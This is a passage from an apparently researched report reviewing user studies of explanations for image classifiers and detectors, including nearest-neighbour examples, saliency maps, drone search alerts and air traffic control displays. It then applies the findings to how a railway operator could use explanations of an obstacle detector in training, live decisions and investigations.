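Seeing the nearest images helped people accept more correct labels and reject more wrong ones on ImageNet, but on dog images it made them accept more correct and more wrong labels.

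Most of the drop in accuracy on dogs came from the adversarial images. Going by the averages, people judged about 68% of these correctly with confidence alone and about 58% with the nearest images. On the unaltered dog photographs, the gap was less than two percentage points (58.33% against 56.73%).

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the poor results on dogs to a lack of knowledge about breeds. This is plausible, but people who said they knew the breed did no better with the nearest images (56.4%) than people who said they didn't (57.8%). People may recognise a breed's name without being able to tell the breed from a similar one.

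The ranking also depends on how often the classifier is wrong. The researchers had chosen photographs of varying difficulty, including many on which ResNet-34 was confident but wrong. To estimate the results in ordinary use, they left out the adversarial images and weighted the others by how often each combination of difficulty and correctness occurs in the original datasets. With this weighting, people shown the nearest images scored highest on dogs, at 82.88%. Automatically accepting every label above a fixed confidence scored 81.14%, and people shown confidence alone or a saliency map scored lower than that. ResNet-34 labels about 77% of these dog photographs correctly, so accepting its labels more readily improves accuracy.

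On ImageNet, the same weighting removes most of the difference between examples and maps. People with saliency maps reached up to 88.77%, compared with 84.79% for confidence alone and 80.79% for the classifier alone. The nearest images improved on confidence alone by about four points, roughly as much as the best map did.

### Marking the matching parts

If people accept wrong labels because the nearest images look similar overall, it might help to show them which parts the classifier compared. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, built two classifiers that do this. The better one for people judging birds was CHM-Corr, which works in three steps:

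1. It finds the 50 training images with the most similar features overall.
2. It divides the new photograph into 49 patches, finds the corresponding patch in each of the 50 images, and ranks the images by their five best-matching pairs.
3. The 20 highest-ranked images vote on the label.

The user sees up to five of these images from the winning class, with boxes around the matching parts. Here the training images determine the label, whereas in the 2021 experiment a program retrieved them after ResNet-34 had assigned it.

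The researchers tested several classifiers and explanations with 709 people, about 60 for each combination of explanation and dataset. Half of the labels were wrong. The next table gives the results for photographs of 200 bird species. Some of the acceptance and rejection rates are calculated from the reported accuracy and the overall share of labels accepted.

| | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected | All judged correctly | d′ | c |
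|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no explanation | 89.9% | 41.2% | 65.5% | 1.05 | −0.75 |
| Nearest-neighbour classifier, plain images | 96.3% | 33.2% | 64.8% | 1.35 | −1.11 |
| CHM-Corr, plain images | 92.7% | 38.8% | 65.7% | 1.17 | −0.87 |
| CHM-Corr, matching parts marked | 86.0% | 53.5% | 69.7% | 1.17 | −0.50 |

People who saw the matching parts rejected many more wrong labels, and their overall accuracy was significantly higher than that of the other three groups. In one case, two classifiers mislabelled a flycatcher as a different species. All four people who saw plain nearest neighbours accepted the label, while all three who saw CHM-Corr's marked parts rejected it.

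But the d′ values suggest that the marks didn't help people tell right labels from wrong ones. CHM-Corr's users had the same d′ with and without them, and d′ was also similar for the other classifier with marked parts (1.04 with marks, 1.09 without). The marks seem to have made people more doubtful of every label, which raised their accuracy because half of the labels were wrong. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that some of this doubt came from boxes around uninformative patches of background. The higher d′ for the nearest-neighbour classifier is harder to interpret, because its users judged a different set of labels and d′ is very sensitive to small changes in percentages close to 100.

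Making people more doubtful of labels helps only if enough of the labels are wrong. With CHM-Corr, the marks made people 14.7 percentage points more likely to reject a wrong label and 6.7 points less likely to accept a right one. If people keep responding this way, the marks improve overall accuracy only when more than about 31% of the labels are wrong. CHM-Corr mislabels only about 17% of the bird photographs, and at that rate people would judge about 80.5% of the labels correctly with the marks and 83.7% without them.

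On ImageNet, the marks made no significant difference, and the group without any explanation did best, at 81.56%, compared with 75.76% for the group with plain nearest neighbours. Each group judged labels from a different classifier, so some may have had easier mistakes to spot, which could explain the apparent conflict with the 2021 result. The earlier experiment is the better test of examples on ImageNet because everyone in it judged the same classifier.

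*Advancing Post Hoc Case Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* found, in a study with 163 people, that marking the matching parts of two images can also make a wrong label look more acceptable. Participants saw 24 misclassified photographs, each with the nearest training image, and rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the label was correct. For half of the photographs, boxes marked the matching part in both images. In one of the two sets of photographs, the boxes raised the average rating of four ambiguous images from 2.83 to 3.04. One ambiguous image showed a pot pie decorated with lemons, which the classifier had labelled "lemon".

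The evidence is weak because the researchers singled out the ambiguous images after seeing the ratings, and the effect was significant only in a one-sided test (p = 0.036). They interpret the effect as better calibration, since a lemon really is in the picture, but the same effect could make an operator more sympathetic to a wrong detection. They also cite earlier work by Kenny and colleagues in which examples changed people's judgments of how correct misclassifications were.

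### People and classifier as a team

Nguyen and colleagues also estimated what would happen if the classifier handled the images on which it was confident and people judged the rest. They combined the classifier's results above a confidence threshold with people's existing answers below it, without testing an actual team.

| | ImageNet, classifier alone | ImageNet, team | Birds, classifier alone | Birds, team |
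|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no explanation | 86.11% | 88.63% | 87.38% | 87.45% |
| Nearest neighbours | 85.95% | 87.24% | 87.40% | 86.66% |
| CHM-Corr, parts marked | 85.36% | 87.89% | 85.48% | 86.25% |

Averaged over four classifiers, the human-AI team gained 2.11 percentage points over the classifier alone on ImageNet and 0.02 on birds. On both datasets, the team without explanations did best. CHM-Corr gained the most on birds, but it started from a lower score.

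The paper also reports that teams beat "humans alone", its term for people who judged every label with the classifier's help. Their accuracy was at most 81.56% on ImageNet and 69.72% on birds. This comparison is unfair to them because half of the labels they judged were wrong, while the other scores reflect the classifier's normal error rate. At that error rate, the people who judged ResNet-50 without explanations would have scored about 88% on ImageNet, more than the classifier alone and almost as much as the team. On birds, they would have scored about 83%, still below the classifier.

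The team scores have a similar weakness. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, 90% of the labels used to score people's decisions were wrong, compared with about 63% of all labels below the threshold. If people tend to reject labels with low confidence, the team scores are higher than they would be in practice.

### Examples chosen to teach

Bayesian Teaching chooses examples that should lead a learner to the right conclusion about the classifier, rather than the most similar images. In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) tested it with 631 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk. This was a simulation test, in which participants had to predict which of two labels a version of ResNet-50 had given to a photograph, not decide whether the label was right.

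In one case, the classifier had labelled a photograph of a barn "flagpole". The method tests sets of four training images, two of flagpoles and two of barns, on a computer model of the learner. If, for example, the model rates the photograph's fit with the flagpole images at 0.6 and with the barn images at 0.1, it predicts "flagpole" with a probability of 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1) = 0.86. Yang and colleagues counted a set as helpful if this probability was above 0.8. Some participants saw helpful sets, and others saw sets for which the probability varied from 0 to 1. Some groups also saw saliency maps made from 1,000 random masks, much like those of D-RISE.

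The classifier was wrong on 100 of the 150 photographs. The table compares people who saw helpful examples and maps with people who saw neither.

| | No explanation | Helpful examples and maps |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs predicted | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Wrong outputs predicted | 32.5% | 44.0% |
| All outputs predicted | 49.8% | 55.0% |

Without explanations, people mostly assumed that the classifier would output the same label they would have chosen. Explanations weakened this assumption, which made people more accurate when the classifier was wrong and less accurate when it was right. Even then, they did only slightly better than guessing between the two labels.

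The larger experiment separated the effects of the maps from those of the examples. Maps helped people predict wrong outputs but made them worse at predicting correct ones. This fits Müller's review of 68 studies, where maps helped people judge an AI mostly when its output was wrong. Showing examples made no significant difference overall. Helpful examples were better than the varied sets when the classifier was right, but not significantly different when it was wrong. Maps helped most with errors on familiar classes, and examples helped most with correct outputs on unfamiliar ones.

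Yang and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of explanation complement each other. In the 2021 experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, however, the nearest images also helped people reject wrong ImageNet labels, while Grad-CAM did not. The results may differ because the tasks did. People checking a label can reject it as soon as the examples look unlike the photograph, but people predicting the classifier's output must also work out whether the classifier would overlook that difference.

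The definition of "helpful" is also risky for an operator. Examples count as helpful if they lead to the classifier's answer, so when the classifier is wrong, the method selects the images that best support the mistake. For the signpost mistaken for a person, it would choose the people who look most like a signpost. These images might help a developer understand the detector, but they could make a hurried operator more willing to accept the false detection.

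### What would have to hold for detections

The results could carry over to a detector's boxes only if the system retrieved examples for a single box instead of a whole image, which is still untested. The examples would also have to come from the class on the label, as in the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues. If the screen showed a traffic light beside the signpost, the operator would be comparing the signpost with a different class, which none of the tests with the nearest images covered.

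She would also have to see the difference between the object and the examples. A signpost shown beside three photographs of people is closer to the case of the bee-eater and the lorikeets than to that of the two dog breeds, so examples might help her reject the label. But if the signpost fills a large part of the image, she can already see that it isn't a person. Examples would be more useful for a distant object 20 pixels wide, but a post and a person are hard to tell apart at that size. The nearest examples might show equally blurred people and lead her to accept the false alarm.

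A railway would also have to test training examples separately in ordinary periods and in periods when the detector often fails. If the examples mainly make operators more willing to accept the detector's output, they could help in ordinary periods but do harm when the detector is often wrong.

Plain training examples can be retrieved quickly. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, an efficient search classified 1,000 ImageNet photographs in about 17 seconds. CHM-Corr, which ranks images by their matching parts, took about 11 seconds per photograph, too slow for a moving train.

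These experiments used classifiers, whose labels have no position, so the results give no evidence on whether examples help people notice a badly placed box. Participants also had only one label to judge per image. An operator looking at ten boxes would have to compare each with its own three examples, and might skip the comparison that matters.

A missed detection differs most from the cases the experiments tested, because the operator has no label to accept or reject. The system could retrieve training frames that resemble the whole scene at the tunnel, but the closest ones might all show an empty track, which would seem to confirm that nobody is there.

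## Evidence from operators under time pressure

There seems to be no published experiment in which working operators used explanations of an image detector while something was going wrong. The Siemens factory workers were experienced, but they inspected circuit boards as a routine task. Müller's study of missed people near railway tracks tested laypeople and included no explanations. The table lists four studies that each share some features with the train operator's situation, ordered roughly from closest to most distant.

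| | Participants | Image detections | Wrong outputs | Time pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone search and rescue | 8 emergency staff and drone specialists | Yes, simulated | False alarms, but no misses | Yes |
| Heat maps for air traffic control | 11 instructors and former controllers, 10 students | No | Not tested | Slight |
| Interviews about air traffic control | 8 licensed controllers | No | Only discussed | None |
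| Alerts about cyber-attacks on drones | 57 people with AI experience | No | 6 of 20 alerts | None |

### Drone search and rescue

The closest evidence comes from a 2023 Danish student thesis with only eight participants. Five worked for the national emergency management agency, one worked for a search-drone company, and two were professional drone pilots. They took part online, on their own computers.

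Each participant watched a map on which five simulated drones searched for a missing person. When a drone detected something, a pin appeared on the map. Clicking the pin opened a photograph with a red box around the object, next to a description of the missing person. Participants could ignore the alert or mark it for inspection, which in a real search would take colleagues away from other work. In half the rounds, the screen also showed an explanation, which gave the type of object (human, clothing or trash), its colours and a confidence score. The researchers drew the boxes and wrote the explanations by hand, so the experiment didn't involve a real detector.

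Each round lasted two and a half minutes, with about 6 alerts a minute in the easy rounds and 14 in the hard ones.

| | Without explanations | With explanations | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per alert | 3.8 s | 3.7 s | 0.738 |
| Relevant alerts wrongly ignored (approximate) | 23% | 44% | 0.052 |
| Perceived workload, out of 100 | 54.2 | 48.5 | 0.063 |

(The analysis used the square roots of the error rates, so the percentages in the second row are converted back and only rough.)

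None of these differences is statistically significant, but participants may have ignored relevant alerts almost twice as often with explanations (second row). Ignoring such an alert could mean leaving the missing person behind. All eight participants still preferred the version with explanations.

The confidence score may have misled participants. It applied only to the type of object, so 95% for "clothing" didn't mean that the clothing belonged to the missing person. Participants rated the score as the most useful part of the explanation, and some of their comments suggest that they treated it as advice on what to do. Alternatively, they may have compared the listed colours with the missing person's description and looked less carefully at the photograph.

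The thesis had only eight participants, too few to settle this. The two researchers also decided which alerts deserved an inspection, and they excluded 36 of the 100 from the error count as ambiguous. A detector normally reports the object type and confidence, so only the colours added to its usual output. Because every decision started with an alert, the experiment provides no evidence about people the drones failed to detect.

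Participants spent 4.3 seconds on each alert in the easy rounds and 3.2 seconds in the hard ones, without a clear increase in errors. Operators this busy need explanations they can understand within a few seconds.

*From transparency to trust* (July 2026) outlines a PhD project at Tilburg University on object detection in defence. The project will develop an explanation method for detectors that combine infrared and ordinary colour images, and ask people in different defence roles what they expect from explanations. The last step is an experiment with actual detector explanations, to test whether they support well-founded trust or lead to over-reliance when the detector's reliability changes. The paper reports no results.

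Showing how much the detector relies on each camera might help an operator decide what to do. If the colour image is useless at a dark tunnel mouth and the detector isn't using the infrared image, the operator could look at the infrared image herself.

### Heat maps for air traffic controllers

Air traffic controllers regularly make urgent decisions with computer support, so several research groups have studied explanations with controllers as participants. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025) tested a program that proposes how to redirect aircraft to keep them from coming too close to each other. The 21 participants were 11 experts, mostly instructors at a French training school, and 10 students about to finish their training.

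One display showed only the proposed flight paths and the instructions for the pilots. The other added a heat map with safe course changes in green and dangerous ones in red. Unlike a saliency map, this heat map showed the alternatives the program had considered. Controllers could see whether an aircraft could turn left instead of right, and how long they could delay the turn.

Cartocci and colleagues estimated mental workload from electrical brain activity recorded with a headset. Workload was lower with the heat map (p = 0.034), for experts and students alike. However, the choice of display accounted for only 1.6% of the variation in measured workload, while differences between people accounted for more than 90%. The heat map had no significant effect on a measure of acceptance also based on brain activity (p = 0.070). Participants didn't expect the heat map to improve their work more than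 the plain display would (p = 0.620). The researchers didn't report whether the heat map helped participants resolve conflicts better.

They did report that participants were more willing to use the program with the heat map (p = 0.048). However, an earlier paper, *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control* (Hurter, Degas and colleagues, 2024), describes what appears to be the same experiment with the same 21 people. It combined the same two questions, whether participants would like to use the tool in future and whether they liked the display, and found the plain display significantly more acceptable than the heat map (p = 0.033). Because the results conflict, neither is good evidence about what controllers want.

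The result was clearer in the interviews, where all 11 experts preferred the plain display, mainly because it let them decide faster. Some participants worried that the heat map would cover important information on the radar screen. Students were more open to the heat map, but only three of the ten chose it for future use, while six chose the plain display.

The time pressure was also mild. Participants watched 45 seconds of traffic, studied the proposal for 30 to 60 seconds and then drew their own solution. They handled one conflict at a time, whereas a working controller also has to watch the rest of the sector. A display that reduces workload under these conditions might increase it during a busy shift.

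### When controllers want an explanation

Experts who prefer a plain display during a conflict may still want an explanation at other times. *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with eight licensed air traffic controllers from four countries, each lasting two to three and a half hours. The controllers imagined that an AI system had detected a conflict in a busy sector and proposed a solution, then said whether they would need an explanation for each of 11 purposes.

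All eight operators wanted an explanation to help them write a report afterwards, and seven wanted one to justify the decision to a supervisor. Six wanted explanations to learn from the system, and six to understand why it had treated two similar conflicts differently. Only half wanted one when they disagreed with the proposal. Some of the others said they would already have made up their minds or wouldn't have time to study the system's reasons.

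Seven of the eight controllers needed no explanation when they agreed with the proposal, and the eighth wanted one only on request. This saves time, but nobody checks the system's reasons when the person and the system make the same mistake. If the train's detector and the operator both miss the crouching worker, the operator accepts that the line is clear and has no reason to ask for an explanation.

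Five of the eight didn't want an explanation when they doubted the system, partly because they would distrust the explanation too. One controller did want explanations, to become more comfortable with the system. An explanation may therefore not help much when an operator has just seen the detector fail badly.

The controllers also ranked the purposes by importance. Safety came first, with a median rank of 1.5, while reports and communication with supervisors came last, at 9.25 and 9.5. The differences between the rankings weren't significant overall (p = 0.098), but controllers seemed to want explanations most for tasks they considered less important. For live work, they suggested a "Why?" button that would show a short text or highlight the relevant aircraft. For reviews, they wanted more detail, linked to a replay of the radar picture.

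These are opinions about an imagined system, and people may behave differently with a real one. In the drone search, everyone liked the explanations, but there was no sign that the explanations improved their decisions.

### A dashboard and a chatbot for checking alerts

More time doesn't necessarily protect people from over-reliance. In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, Nguyen, Xuan and colleagues (2026) asked 57 people to check alerts about cyber-attacks on drone networks after the event. The alerts came from a program that analysed network traffic and flight data, not images. Participants had experience with AI but didn't have to be working operators.

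Participants judged 20 alerts, 14 of which the program had classified correctly. The researchers included some alerts on which the program had high confidence but was wrong and others on which it had low confidence but was right, so participants couldn't rely on the confidence score alone. One group saw only the program's verdict. Another had a dashboard that showed which measurements had influenced the verdict and let them test how changing a measurement would affect it. The third could ask a chatbot, which used the same explanation methods and summarised the results in ordinary language.

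Participants made a first judgement without the explanations and could change it afterwards, which shows when the advice helped and when it misled them.

| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that agreed with the program | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Wrong first judgements corrected when the program was right | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Right first judgements kept when the program was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |
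| Correct final decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Both kinds of explanation improved overall accuracy, but accepting all of the program's verdicts would have given 70% accuracy. The dashboard group scored only slightly higher than that, and the chatbot group barely higher. When the program contradicted their correct judgements, participants with the chatbot gave up nearly nine out of ten of them.

The statistical tests compare all three groups at once, so they don't establish that the chatbot is worse than the dashboard. Nguyen and colleagues suspect the chatbot's fluent answers made the advice easier to accept without checking the data. They suggest such systems should make users compare the claim with the evidence before confirming a decision.

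A chatbot that explains the train's detector could cause the same problem. "The detector recognised a round head above an upright body" seems more convincing than a saliency map with a red patch on a signpost, but it adds no evidence if it only describes the patch.

### Detail and timing in aviation guidance

A concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives guidance on AI systems that assist people or work with them. As quoted by Fennedy and colleagues, it defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information on how an AI application produces its results, "with the appropriate level of detail and with appropriate timing". Operational explainability applies this to people who use the system at work, and development explainability to designers and auditors.

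Even a correct explanation can fail an operator. A faithful saliency map is too late if it arrives after she has released the train, and a list of 300 prototype similarities is too detailed. The definition also requires an explanation to be reliable, so a plausible but unfaithful map wouldn't meet it however quickly it appeared.

The definition doesn't specify how many seconds are appropriate. *Construal Level Theory (CLT) for Designing Operational Explainability for Human-AI Teaming Interfaces* (Venditti, Minaskan and colleagues, 2025) sets time targets for one system, a control tower assistant at Alicante airport that suggests the order in which aircraft should use the runway. The assistant's explanations come in levels, each adding detail to the one before.

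| Information | When | Target reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Overview of expected traffic | Before and during work | Under 5 seconds |
| New order and the main reason for it | During work | Under 10 seconds |
| Data that led to the change | During work, in calm moments | Under 1 minute |
| Record of all changes | After work | 1 to 5 minutes |

At the second level, the explanation can be just an aircraft's expected arrival time at the runway, and controllers can click for more. Venditti and colleagues adapted the levels from a military model and removed those that controllers found unnecessary in an early trial. The times allowed for taking in the information are design targets, and nobody has measured whether controllers can meet them or decide better with the information.

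Guidance for aviation doesn't bind a railway, but the same questions apply to its detector.

### Training, live decisions and investigations

An explanation has to help the operator more than anything else they could do in the time it takes to compute and read it. The next table makes this comparison for the signpost and the track worker, using reading times estimated from the Alicante targets.

| | Training before duty | Live decision | Investigation afterwards |
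|---|---|---|---|
| Computing time | Hours, before the session | Milliseconds for a gradient map, a minute or more for a masking map | Hours or days |
| Reading time | About a minute per frame | Under 10 seconds | 5 minutes or more per frame |
| Alternative action | Study frames with marked errors and practise predicting the output | Watch the video, hold the train or call someone on site | Change the image and run the detector again |

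Training sessions are short, so the time operators spend reading saliency maps matters much more than the time needed to compute them, which the railway can do overnight. If an operator needs a minute to study a frame with its saliency map but only 15 seconds for one with the errors marked, she can cover 60 frames an hour with maps or 240 with marked errors. She would have to learn much more per frame from the maps to make them worthwhile, and in the experiment by Qi and colleagues they added no measurable benefit.

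Many of the French participants still saw training as the most promising use for detailed explanations. They thought trainees could use the heat map to learn how the program works and then switch to a simpler display on duty. Two of them warned against introducing AI tools too early, because trainees might copy the program's strategies before developing their own. A railway could avoid this by asking trainees to search each frame themselves before they see the detector's boxes.

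Operators have the least time to use an explanation during a live decision. A train travelling at 80 km/h covers about 220 metres in 10 seconds, so an operator who thinks she has seen someone should brake before reading anything. At the signpost, the train has already braked by itself, and she has to decide whether to release it. She could wait 70 seconds for a masking map and spend another 10 reading it, or use those 80 seconds to watch the video and call someone on site. By calling, she can find out whether anybody is on the line, which she can't learn from the map. A gradient map avoids the wait but can't show her this either.

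A quick saliency map could still help her expect false alarms at similar signposts further along the line. But she might also start dismissing every alarm near a signpost, even when a person is standing next to it. The screen could reduce this risk by showing the video of each new alarm before any explanation.

At the tunnel, where there is no detection to explain, it would be sensible for the operator to respond to a failure monitor's warning by slowing the train and searching the picture. Studying a heat map of the scene would take some of the time she needs for that search.

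An investigation offers the most time and the best alternatives to relying on a single map. The developer can cover the plate or the equipment cabinet to test its effect, but only if the railway has saved the original frames and the exact version of the detector. For the missed worker, the developer also needs the rejected candidate boxes or a way to reproduce them.

Unlike live work, an investigation also gives people a reason to prefer explanations that protect them. Two of the controllers interviewed by Fennedy and colleagues thought that an AI system could write a report that protected them. An operator who released the train too early might prefer a saliency map that makes the detector's mistake look understandable, while the supplier might prefer one that suggests the weather caused it. The investigator should therefore write down what the video shows before opening any explanation,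 and include a map in the report only with the results of a test that could have contradicted it.
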